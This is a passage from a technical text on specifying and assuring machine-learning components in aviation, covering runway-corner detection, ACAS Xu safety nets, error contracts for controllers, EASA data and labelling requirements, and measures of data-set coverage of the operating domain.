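They recommend that developers first ask whether the requirement needs machine learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" lacks a complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" has one, and conventional software with suitable sensors can meet it. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, the broader requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid hitting things, but not for one that has to choose what to hit when it cannot avoid a collision.

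Where learning is unavoidable, developers can write necessary conditions and sufficient conditions. Being less than eight feet tall is a necessary condition for a pedestrian, so the detector should reject anything taller. Being a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, all properly connected, is a sufficient condition. However, "leg" is as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian", so a program may be unable to check this condition. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame, which software can fit to an image.

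Runways have simpler geometry. If someone mirrors a picture from left to right, the runway in it should move to the mirrored position. Let *m* be the operation that mirrors an image, and *m*′ the one that mirrors the corner positions and swaps the left corners with the right ones. The property is then

‖ *f*(*m*(*x*)) − *m*′(*f*(*x*)) ‖ ≤ 2 pixels, for every *x* in *X*

Here *X* is the set of images with a visible runway within the operational design domain. In words, the component must find each corner of the mirrored runway in the mirrored picture to within two pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call a rule of this form an equivariant. Under an invariant, the output must stay the same when the input changes, for instance when snow appears in the scene.

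Developers can test the mirror property without labels by running the component on any flight image and its mirror image, then comparing the results. They can also build the property in by averaging the result for each image with the result for its mirror image, flipped back. The average satisfies the property exactly for every image, including unseen ones, but it can still be wrong. If the component finds the runway in one version and a taxiway in the other, the average lies on the grass between them, so it would be safer to treat a large disagreement as a sign that the output is invalid.

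A formal statement can also be wrong. Agogino and colleagues describe a NASA tool that turns requirements in restricted English into logical formulas. One example is for an aircraft that taxis using a camera. In English, the requirement is that the aircraft should very rarely turn more than 35 degrees off course. The formula has the inequality the wrong way round, so it literally requires that the aircraft almost never be within 35 degrees of its course. The tool can check a set of requirements for conflicts, but not yet when they involve probabilities, as this one does. An engineer would have to find the error by reading the formula or simulating it.

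### How much error a controller can tolerate

Agogino and colleagues note that the scores developers use for a model are hard to relate to safety objectives. A contract between the learned component and the part that uses its output, such as a controller, can link the scores to those objectives. The component's developers promise to keep its error within a limit, and the controller's designers promise safe behaviour as long as the error stays within that limit.

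The taxiing aircraft makes a convenient example, because the system requirement is that it should hardly ever be more than eight metres from the centreline. Suppose the controller corrects a tenth of the estimated offset at each step:

*dₜ*₊₁ = *dₜ* − 0.1 · (*dₜ* + *eₜ*) + *wₜ*

Here *d* is the true offset, *e* is the error in the camera's estimate, and *w* is the drift that wind causes in one step. Suppose the drift never exceeds 0.2 metres and the component keeps its error within six metres. If the aircraft is within eight metres of the centreline at one step, then at the next

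|*dₜ*₊₁| ≤ 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 = 8

The aircraft therefore stays within eight metres at every later step. This simple controller can tolerate an error of six metres, which is probably far more than a developer would guess. By the same equation, a single error of 20 metres moves the aircraft only two metres, which the controller then corrects, but the same error at every step would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

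The controller's side of the contract has been proved, but nobody can prove the component's side for all images, so developers have to test it. Agogino and colleagues describe a way to use the test results even when the component sometimes exceeds the limit. In a model of the whole system, engineers replace the network with a table showing how often the network mistakes each class of input for another, then calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The accuracy of the result depends on the images used to build the table. A simple table also treats each image as independent of the last, so it would understate the danger from errors that persist.

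A contract is harder to write for the runway system, because the pilots act as the controller and no equation describes them well. The team would have to use simulator trials to find out how much error is tolerable.

### When a table already gives the answer

Some components learn a function that engineers have already calculated. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers used optimisation to calculate the best advisory for each situation and stored the results in tables. Given the previous advisory and six quantities that describe the encounter, the tables return one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), the tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older avionics, while a proposed replacement,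 a set of 45 neural networks, needs about 3 megabytes.

The functional requirement for such a network fits on one line. For every state *s* in the table *T*, the network *N* must give the same advisory:

*N*(*s*) = *T*(*s*)

Developers can check this by running the network on every entry in the table. Where the network disagrees with the table, they can store the correct advisory in a small extra table called a safety net. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first and uses the network only if there is no entry there. The combined system then agrees with the original table at every entry, however many errors the network makes, but more errors require a larger safety net.

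Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced this design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verification software to check whether the network's advisories were consistent with the table throughout each box. Boxes that failed the check, or that the software could not decide, went into the safety net. In the two best designs, the networks agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases. The safety nets took up 162 and 39 kilobytes, and the networks 122 and 218 megabytes. The study covered one value of the time to closest approach and one speed for each aircraft.

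Christensen, Stefani and colleagues published the first reproducible version in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026). They used simplified, open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance and checked every point on a grid of states.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| States checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of states the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
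| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The developers trained and tested the networks on the same complete set of states. This is harmless here because the task is to memorise a finite table with no unseen entries, but it would be a serious mistake for the runway component. Christensen and colleagues argue that using the complete set also satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation bounds, since the gap between performance in development and in service is zero on the grid.

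The guarantee covers only the states at the grid points. The system rounds each state to the nearest point, and the horizontal grid has only 41 values for each angle, or one every nine degrees. The original tables instead interpolate between points, and Damour and colleagues used boxes that cover continuous regions.

The savings are also less impressive than they look, because Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs, while their simplified systems have far fewer states. A plain list with one byte per state would return the same advisories and take about 2 megabytes for the horizontal system and 36 for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding networks and safety nets combined. The researchers propose more compact storage, which would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Compression would be much more useful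 for a full-scale ACAS Xu, which would have around 1.2 billion states in each of its parts, but nobody has yet built a safety net of that size.

Safety nets suit functions with a manageable list of states and a trusted answer for each, and the runway component has neither. Even for ACAS Xu, agreement with the table proves only that the network is as good as the table, and the safety net will preserve any bad advice the table contains.

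### Whether a few properties are enough

Before safety nets, researchers mostly checked the ACAS Xu networks against selected properties. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explained that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work cannot show that a network is free of faults, because its inputs vary continuously. Their solver can prove that a small network never gives a particular wrong advisory anywhere in a defined region. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports a similar method that found some regions to be completely safe and others to be safe only for certain advisories.

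Such properties are few and may have little to do with accidents. Katz and colleagues checked ten, and most encounters fall under none of them. Violations may also be unimportant. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports inputs for which one of the networks changed its advisory when it should not have, but ACAS Xu experts considered these cases borderline and of little interest. A check on single advisories can also miss a serious fault. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the networks failed a check on the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input.

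The mirror property has the same weakness. A component that mistakes a taxiway for the runway will probably mark the mirrored taxiway in the mirrored picture, and so pass the test while making the most dangerous error on the team's list.

Salay and Czarnecki reply that even a partial specification covers inputs that no data set contains. No airport is the mirror image of Heathrow, so no flight can supply pictures of one, but the mirror property still defines how the component must behave on such pictures. Developers can also use partial specifications to generate training images, find errors in the data and check outputs in flight. These are good reasons to write such properties, but not to treat a short list of them as a specification.

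The list will be more useful if the team starts from the hazards. To catch a taxiway mistaken for the runway, the team could require the marked strip to have the right width for its distance. From 3,000 metres away, a 45-metre-wide runway takes up about 43 pixels, and a 23-metre-wide taxiway about 22. The check needs the distance from another instrument and the runway's width from a database. It would not help at small airports where the runway is also 23 metres wide.

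## Data requirements, data sets and labels

Written requirements and geometric checks don't specify most of the runway component's behaviour. The component learns it from images, so the applicant has to write requirements for the images too. EASA calls these data quality requirements and asks for them in objective DA-04.

Data requirements follow from decisions the engineers have already made. If the component must locate each corner in an image to within five pixels, for example, the labels must be more accurate than that, because label errors would make the component's own errors harder to measure.

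### The eight items in DA-04

EASA lists eight matters that the requirements must cover at a minimum. The runway examples are invented.

| Item | Requirement for the runway component |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the intended use | Every image shows an approach from a forward-facing camera |
| Origin | The record for each image names the flight and the camera |
| Labelling process | Two people label each real image, and a third settles differences of more than two pixels |
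| Format, accuracy and resolution | Images are 2,000 pixels wide, with corner labels accurate to two pixels |
| Traceability through all later operations | A log lists every crop, correction and change of size |
| Protection against corruption | A checksum confirms that no file has changed in storage or transmission |
| Completeness and representativeness | The images cover every runway surface at every range of sun heights, in stated proportions |
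| Independence of the training, validation and test sets | No airport supplies images to more than one set |

EASA's suggested method starts from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data. It adds a requirement for timeliness, which is confidence that the data will still apply when the component is in use. An image taken before an airport repainted its runway threshold would not meet that requirement.

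The applicant chooses the numbers in the data requirements, but EASA expects stricter requirements for components with a higher assurance level. For a low-criticality component, for example, it might accept some overlap between the test set and the training and validation sets.

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues group data requirements under four properties. One is relevance, which is how closely the data match the conditions of use. For a car, they suggest requiring images taken from a camera position like the one on the finished vehicle, to keep aerial views out of the training set. The runway team could write: "Every real image shall come from a camera within half a metre of its position on the production aircraft."

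Completeness means that the data cover each way conditions can vary. A completeness requirement for runway images might be: "The images shall include dry, wet and snow-covered runways, each in full sun, under cloud and in twilight."

Accuracy depends heavily on the labels. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a pedestrian takes up more than a single point, so a requirement to locate people to within 50 centimetres is ambiguous until labellers know which part of the person to mark. They suggest the part nearest the road. For the runway, the requirement could be: "Each label shall mark where the outer edge of the threshold line meets the outer edge of the side line, to within two pixels."

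Balance concerns how the samples are distributed. A data set with equal numbers in each class can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male. The runway team might require that no airport supply more than 2% of the training images and that at least 10% of them show twilight.

If only one approach in fifty takes place in twilight, the training set would contain five times the proportion of twilight approaches that crews meet. This probably helps the network learn, but it would distort an estimate of performance in service. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that developers evaluating operational performance include each condition in the proportion they expect in operation. The team therefore needs one mix of conditions for training and another for that evaluation.

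### From collection to three data sets

EASA sets seven objectives for managing the data. The first six cover the steps from collection to allocation, and the seventh, DM-07, requires the applicant to verify the data throughout. A mistake at any of the six steps can change what the component does even if the requirements stay the same.

| Objective | What enters | What leaves | An error that changes the behaviour |
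|---|---|---|---|
| DM-01, collection | The operational design domain and the data requirements | Recordings from known sources | Every flight takes place in summer, so the fields around the runway are always green |
| DM-02, labelling | Recordings and labelling instructions | Images with corner positions | A new supplier marks the edge of the tarmac instead of the painted line |
| DM-03, planning the preparation | The data requirements | A list of operations | The plan halves the image size, which leaves a distant runway seven pixels wide |
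| DM-04, cleaning | Labelled images | Images in one format, with faults corrected or removed | A filter for badly exposed images deletes most of the twilight |
| DM-05, choosing features | Cleaned data | Quantities that suit the learning program | In a collision-avoidance system, a conversion confuses knots with metres per second |
| DM-06, allocation | Prepared data | Training, validation and test sets | All the sloping runways go into the validation set, so the network never trains on one and the test never includes one |

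DM-05 often does not apply to images, because the network finds its own features.

For data collection, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) recommends a data set specification, which lists the attributes the team must vary and the conditions for collecting each group of data. With such a list, the team would have seen before flying that all the flights were planned for summer.

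Teams also make extra images by rotating, cropping or mirroring existing ones. If a program adds a mirrored copy of every image but doesn't swap the left and right corner labels, the labels in half the training set will be inconsistent with those in the other half. EASA therefore wants a mechanism to confirm that the data still meet the requirements after each change. Counting the twilight images before and after cleaning would catch the faulty exposure filter.

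### A runway data set designed from the operating conditions

A group of mostly French aerospace and research organisations has published work on many of these steps. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a free data set of runways seen from approaching aeroplanes. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) then uses it to show how to turn operating conditions into data requirements. The data set is for a detector that draws a box around the runway. A later stage finds the runway's corners within the box, and conventional software calculates the aeroplane's position from them.

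Cappi and colleagues begin with six parameters that describe where an aeroplane may be on a normal approach and which way it may point. A camera measures none of these, so the team calculates where the runway can appear in the image. If a corner lies *X* metres to the side of the camera's axis and *Z* metres ahead, its horizontal distance from the centre of the image is

*u* = *f* · *X* / *Z*

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, about 2,750 for the invented runway camera. Ranges of distance and angle become ranges for the runway's position, size and shape in the picture. Specialists then list the other things that matter in the image, such as painted markings. Finally, the team writes requirements for the suitability of the image source, completeness, representativeness and accuracy, and checks the images against them.

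The checks showed that few images have the runway filling much of the frame, as it does when the aeroplane is close. Cappi and colleagues warn that this may bias training. In the real images, the runway also tends to sit slightly below and to the right of centre, apparently because of where the cameras were in the cockpits.

Practical limits narrowed the operating conditions in two places. An ordinary detector cannot tell which of two parallel runways the crew wants, so Cappi and colleagues excluded positions from which an aeroplane could be approaching more than one. They also generated the images with Google Earth Studio, which could not show bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the system to clear daylight. They documented both limits and passed them back to the system level, which is what a system designer needs. The restriction to one runway was a serious limitation,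 however. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) note in *LARD 2.0* that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, and their new version includes such airports.

| | LARD (2023) | LARD 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 metres from the threshold |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
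| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side | Up to 3° either side |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway's direction) | Up to 10° | Up to 24°, or 18.5° in the last 2,500 metres |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −15° to +5° |
| Roll | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, narrowing to 10° |
| Synthetic images | 14,433 for training, 2,221 for testing | About 110,000 in all |
| Real images | 103, for testing | None |
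| Airports in the synthetic images | 16 for training, 40 for testing | 260, split about equally |

The yaw range in the table matters most in crosswinds. The 14-degree turn into the wind described earlier is outside the 2023 version's range but inside the 2026 version's.

Designers also have to decide how to divide the images among runways. Ducoffe and colleagues made about 451 training images per runway, reasoning that thousands would be too alike and a few dozen would miss extreme combinations of the parameters. Bougacha and colleagues planned 30 images per runway from each of five image sources, for about 980 runways.

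That plan comes to 147,000 images, and the team kept about three-quarters of them. It discarded images in which the camera was inside a hillside, for example, or in which the runway markings were badly degraded. Each rejection was reasonable, but the finished set may under-represent approaches over high ground and runways with worn paint. Checking this would require comparing the discarded images with the plan.

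### For and against synthetic images

Synthetic images are easy to label because, once someone has recorded the coordinates of a runway's corners, a program can calculate the labels for any number of views. Ducoffe and colleagues included only 103 real images because labelling them by hand took so long. Simulators can also produce situations that would be dangerous or rare in flight, and a team can choose how many of each to generate.

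The main objection is that the synthetic images may differ from the camera's images in ways that people overlook but that affect a network. Google does not disclose how its tool processes satellite photographs. Cappi and colleagues accept that a team needs evidence before treating synthetic images as equivalent to real ones, but leave that evidence to future work.

Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors that differed only in the sources of their training images. The sources included flight simulators and virtual globes, which drape satellite photographs over terrain. The detector trained only on X-Plane, a flight simulator, did well on X-Plane images and poorly on images from the other four sources. The one trained on all five sources had the best average. EASA lists reliance on a single source among the errors a data team should look for, and this experiment supports that warning.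 But all the test images were synthetic, so the experiment does not show how well the detectors would work with a real camera.

The tools also limit which weather conditions a data set can cover. LARD 2.0 covers only good weather because some of its sources cannot simulate other conditions, although its two flight simulators can. It therefore does not currently cover the light rain that the runway component's domain includes.

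EASA says the test set should "ideally" consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an existing model, since a high-fidelity model can supply all the correct answers. *Dataset Definition Standard* recommends validating the system on data from the actual camera and processing chain. Hawkins and colleagues add that a simulator might need its own approval process.

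Synthetic images are riskier to use for testing than for training. A flaw in synthetic training images lowers the component's accuracy on real images, but a test on real images can reveal this. The same flaw in the test images can hide the component's errors. A team that can afford only a few flights should therefore use them to collect test images.

### Labelling instructions as requirements

Labellers need to know what counts as a runway, where its corners are and what to do when they cannot see a corner. The labelling instructions determine what the network learns, so they are part of the specification. EASA expects the applicant to create, refine and review them, and to set the quality requirements if another company does the labelling.

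Interviews with carmakers suggest that practice has often been looser. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry, then a workshop with 25 people, including five of the interviewees. They found that companies often sent images to outside labellers without clear requirements. One interviewee described hundreds of labellers interpreting the same instructions differently, so that the same type of object was classed differently from one image to the next. The interviewee considered this a bigger problem than labels that were two pixels out.

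Workshop participants voted on which labelling problems mattered most. Consistency came top with five of the 31 votes cast on labelling (16%), and pixel precision got none. That is a small number of votes, but the interviews suggest the same. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) appears to draw on the same interviews, so it should not count as separate confirmation. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), based on ten interviews in the car and telecommunications industries, identifies 17 underlying reasons why such specifications are difficult to write.

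More recently, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reported on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. By then, the companies typically had version-controlled guidelines and measured agreement between labellers. Unusual cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian, were still a problem in 16 of the 19 interviews. One interviewee said that an instruction to mark "only visible parts" of an object can mean different things to different labellers. Longer instructions help only up to a point, because people make more mistakes when the rules are complicated. To save money, one team had cut its manual checks from 10% to 5%.

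Researchers have started to offer tools for managing label quality. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) classifies labelling errors, and practitioners found the classification useful for tracing causes and reviewing suppliers. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes a card for negotiating what the labels must achieve and a template for specifying them for each scenario. A team could use either to decide how to handle awkward cases before labelling starts.

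### Three borderline runways

The runway team would face such cases within days.

When two parallel runways are in view, the component can output only one set of corners, and it has no information about which runway the crew have selected. The team decides to label the runway that the aeroplane is lined up with, using the offset limits in the operational design domain. The network then learns to output the corners of the runway ahead. If the crew have lined up with the wrong runway, the component will guide them accurately towards it, so the system engineers need a separate check against the selected runway.

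Bougacha and colleagues measured the effect of such a choice by training two detectors with the same settings but different labels. For the first, they labelled only runways for which the aeroplane was within the approach limits. For the second, they also labelled runways for which it was narrowly outside them. The test images contained 8,178 runways narrowly outside the limits, of which the first detector found 4,632 and the second found 7,808. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the first detector scored 0.70 and the second 0.63 when only runways within the limits counted as correct. When runways narrowly outside the limits counted too, the first scored 0.65 and the second 0.69.

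A parked airliner may hide one corner of the runway. If the rule were to mark only what is visible, labellers would move that corner to the nearest visible piece of runway. The network would learn that the runway changes shape when an aeroplane stands beside it, and the software would calculate a false deviation from the approach path. The team decides to label the true position of the corner if only one is hidden, and to set the flag to "no runway" if two or more are hidden. The network learns to infer one corner from the other three, but it also learns to withdraw guidance in some cases where a pilot could still see where to land, which raises the rate of missed runways.

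Suppose a team must label images of a closed runway marked with a painted cross. The team decides to label closed runways as runways, although "no runway" seems safer, and to leave closures to the airport notices that crews already check. The reason is that the cross is hard to see from a distance. If it is 15 metres wide and 36 metres long, then from 9,000 metres away on a three-degree approach it would be about five pixels wide and less than one pixel high. The image would look almost exactly like one of an open runway, so giving it the opposite label would make the network either less confident about all distant runways or likely to memorise the scenery around that airport. The safety engineers need to know that, with the labels the team chose, the component will give guidance to closed runways.

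Each decision produces a derived requirement. If it stays in the labellers' handbook, the safety engineers may never see it.

### How often labels are wrong

Neither Heyn and colleagues nor Saeeda and colleagues measured how many labels were wrong, but Hawkins and colleagues cite a measurement from medicine. Three retina specialists labelled a set of images, and each image got the label that the majority chose. When the same specialists instead settled their differences by adjudication, a model's errors fell by 30% with no change to the model. A substantial part of its apparent error rate had come from the labelling method.

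Calculated labels can be wrong too. Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corners in an open worldwide database were usually off by a few metres. By the formula for *u*, a sideways error of three metres shifts a label by about one pixel at a distance of 9,000 metres, but by about 28 pixels at 300 metres. In a hand-made label, a click two pixels from the corner is an error of 20 centimetres at 300 metres, but more than six metres at 9,000. A team that mixes calculated and hand-made labels should check the calculated ones on close images and the hand-made ones on distant images.

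To correct the coordinates, Bougacha and colleagues generated a view of each runway end from directly above. They removed the runways with missing markings, then found the corners with a learned detector trained on 500 hand-labelled images. Any consistent error the detector makes will pass into the labels used to train and test other networks, and nobody would notice it without independent survey data.

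Labellers who disagree give a warning that some labels must be wrong or the instructions unclear. Among the measures that Saeeda and colleagues mention is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of images on which two people agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labellers each decide whether a runway is visible in 1,000 images. Each answers yes for 950, and they agree on 960. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so

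κ = (0.960 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

The labellers agreed on 96% of the images overall, but on only 30 of the 70 images in which at least one of them saw no runway. These are probably the images in which a wrong flag matters most. Kappa also cannot reveal a bad labelling instruction, since two labellers who both follow it will agree perfectly.

### Tracing an image to its source

When someone finds an error in the labels, the team has to find every image it affects. Under the means of compliance DM-07-4, EASA expects unambiguous links from the finished data sets back to the source data, including every intermediate version. The applicant also has to show that each operation on the data is reproducible.

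The record for one runway image might show that it is frame 48,210 from the nose camera on flight 12, and that version 1.4 of a program cropped it. It might also show that labeller 17 marked the corners under version 6 of the instructions, labeller 4 checked them, and the image went into the training set. If the team later finds that the camera had a loose lens, it can remove all images from that camera. If the rule for hidden corners changes in version 7, the team can find the labels that need rechecking.

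Car companies have learned the value of such records from the problems caused by not having them. One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues could not tell which version of the labels had caused which problem, and said that conflicts between versions had destroyed 15% of a set of three-dimensional labels.

Synthetic images are easier to trace. LARD 2.0 stores the aeroplane's position and attitude, the date and time, the target runway and the coordinate database in a scenario file, so another team can regenerate the image. The result may differ if the provider has updated its satellite photographs, so the original team should keep its images as well.

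Data from outside the company are harder to trace to their origin. Ducoffe and colleagues took their real images from landing videos on the internet, which lacked details of the camera and the aeroplane's position. They chose runway corner positions as labels partly because people can mark corners without that information. EASA lets applicants treat a later stage as the origin of external data if they explain how the data were managed before that stage. A runway team that bought such videos could trace each image to a file, but it could not show that the camera was near the position specified in the team's relevance requirement.

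## Checking that the data cover the operating conditions

Once the runway team has collected and labelled its images, it has to show that they cover every part of the operational design domain. EASA (2024), in slides on the MLEAP research project, called a data set complete if it "sufficiently covers the entire space" of that domain. Most of the difficulty is in deciding how much coverage is sufficient. Completeness concerns whether a condition is present, not how often it appears. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes data that covered most conditions but in the wrong proportions.

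### Counting images in cells

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* suggests a way to check data completeness under means of compliance DM-07-1. The team divides each parameter's range into bands, as finely as that parameter requires. Each combination of bands, one from each parameter, forms a cell, and the team counts the images in every cell.

The runway table has eleven parameters, and the crosswind problem adds a twelfth, the direction of the nose. Six of the twelve describe where the aeroplane is and which way it points. With five bands each, they make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The first LARD data set has 14,433 synthetic training images, so it couldn't fill them all even if no two images shared a cell. If *n* images fall at random into *M* equally likely cells, the share left empty is about

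e^(−*n*/*M*)

That is 40% for the 14,433 images, but less than 0.1% for the roughly 110,000 in LARD 2.0. Images filmed on real flights would leave more cells empty, because successive frames of one approach fall into the same few cells.

Combining all twelve parameters gives 5¹² cells, or about 244 million. At 1,800 images per approach, the team would have to film about 136,000 approaches to fill them, even if every image fell in a new cell.

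The result also depends on where the team puts the boundaries. Five equal bands of distance would each be 1,740 metres long. Across the nearest band, the runway's width in the image shrinks from about 430 pixels to 63, but across the farthest it shrinks only from 18 to 14. An image taken 2,000 metres away would fall in the nearest band, so it would count as covering the last moments of the approach. Basing the bands on the runway's size in the image would be better.

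An empty cell may be a gap in the data, or it may describe a case the domain excludes, such as an aeroplane 300 metres from the runway and 560 metres to one side. Someone has to decide which cells matter, and EASA sets no minimum number of images for those that do.

### Removing cells that don't matter

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues tried to make a full count manageable for a simplified vertical collision-avoidance system. Five quantities describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to closest approach and the previous advisory. The researchers divided these quantities into bands, which gave 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. They cut this to 192,000 by merging the nine previous advisories into one band and assuming that the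 other aircraft flies level.

Next they removed encounters that could not become dangerous in time. An aeroplane that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet a minute can come within 100 feet of the other's altitude in *τ* seconds only if the difference *h* is small enough:

|*h*| ≤ 100 + (3,200 / 60) · *τ* feet

With ten seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

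The researchers then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. These fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.4%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.6%). The low figures are unsurprising because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the domain, but they show that a huge data set can leave nearly all of it uncovered. The program also lists the empty cells, and engineers can use each one to define a new simulation.

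Stefani and colleagues call their reduction conservative, which is convincing for the altitude limit but less so for the other steps. The previous advisory affects what the system advises next, yet a cell counts as covered if the data contain just one of the nine advisories. Aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the network doesn't send one back towards the other, and a test should be able to catch that error.

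### Covering pairs of conditions

EASA's objective for testing the trained model, LM-16, requires the applicant to confirm that the performance evaluation covers "all pairs of ODD parameters", which is less demanding than covering every combination of parameter values. Objective IMP-12 applies the same condition to the finished component.

If twelve parameters have five bands each, any two of them, such as sun height and runway surface, can combine in 25 ways. Twelve parameters form 66 pairs, so there are 66 × 25 = 1,650 combinations of two values. Each image has a value for every parameter, so it covers 66 of these combinations.

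Testers call this combinatorial coverage. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number of combinations of *t* values is

C(*k*, *t*) · *v*ᵗ, where C(*k*, *t*) = *k*! / (*t*! (*k* − *t*)!)

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) defines *t*-way coverage as the share of the valid combinations that appear in the data. The table gives the numbers for twelve parameters with five values each.

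| Values combined (*t*) | Combinations | Covered by one image | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,650 | 66 | 25 |
| 3 | 27,500 | 220 | 125 |
| 4 | 309,375 | 495 | 625 |
| 12 | 244,140,625 | 1 | 244,140,625 |

A few dozen carefully chosen images could cover every pair, but that is too few to test a runway detector adequately. The objective therefore needs a minimum number of images per pair, which EASA does not specify. If 110,000 images were spread evenly, each pair would have 4,400.

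Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together. Suppose the component fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft's nose points well to one side. One image might show a low sun and a wet runway with the nose straight, another a low sun and a turned nose over a dry runway, and a third a wet runway and a turned nose with the sun high. Together they cover all three pairs, but the component passes on each image. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that the method assumes most failures involve only a few interacting factors. Covering larger combinations (higher values of *t*) catches more faults but requires more images.

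The choice of factors also changes what pairwise coverage guarantees. *M³-Test* (2026) makes this point about tests that alter both an image and a question about it. If testers treat the kind of alteration and its strength as one factor, pairwise coverage requires testing every alteration of the image with every alteration of the question. If they treat kind and strength as separate factors, it requires fewer tests but covers fewer interactions. The runway team could merge rain and sun height into a single factor with 25 values. Covering every pair of that factor and distance would then cover all 125 combinations of rain, sun height and distance.

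Researchers have recently applied pairwise coverage to simulated driving. *WM-Cov* (2026) sorts scenarios by operating conditions, interaction, risk and other features, then combines two kinds of coverage in one score:

coverage = *α* · Σ *w*ᵢ · *c*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) · *c*ₚ

Here *c*ᵢ is the share of feature *i*'s categories that appear, *w*ᵢ is its weight, and *c*ₚ is the coverage of selected pairs. The weights sum to 1, and *α* sets the balance between category coverage and pair coverage. A single score is convenient for comparing test sets but risky as evidence for certification. With *α* at 0.5, a set that contains every category but only 60% of the pairs still scores 80%. A list of the missing pairs would be more useful to a reviewer. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the broader complaint that combinatorial methods offer no systematic way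 to decide how much coverage is meaningful.

The same counts can compare two data sets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes a measure based on the combinations that appear in one set, *U*, but not in another, *L*:

|*U*ₜ \ *L*ₜ| / |*U*ₜ|

If an airline's first winter of recordings contains 1,200 pairs of values and 60 of them never appeared in training, the training data lack 5% of the pairs, and the team knows which ones to investigate.

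### Measures that don't use cells

Several other measures treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. In the examples below, every parameter runs from 0 to 1.

The convex hull contains every weighted average of the points:

Σ *λᵢxᵢ*, where every *λᵢ* ≥ 0 and Σ *λᵢ* = 1

Coverage is the volume of the data's convex hull divided by the volume of the operating domain. The number of operations needed to compute the hull of *n* points in twelve dimensions can grow as *n*⁶. The hull also includes the gaps between data points, so images from midday and deep twilight would appear to cover every sun height in between, and adding the missing images wouldn't raise the coverage.

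Another measure puts a ball of radius *r* around each point and adds up the volumes:

coverage = *n* · *V* · *rᵈ*

where *d* is the number of parameters and *V* is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If *r* is 0.1, 32 balls have the same total volume as a domain with two parameters, but a domain with twelve needs about 750 billion. Because the sum counts overlaps repeatedly, forty copies of one image would score 126% on two parameters. Developers could instead set each radius by the distance to the nearest neighbours. But *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) warns that outliers then get large balls, so one stray image of a steep approach might appear to cover them all.

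A kernel density estimate spreads each point into a smooth hump *K* of width *h* and averages the humps:

*p*(*x*) = (1 / (*n* · *hᵈ*)) · Σ *K*((*x* − *xᵢ*) / *h*)

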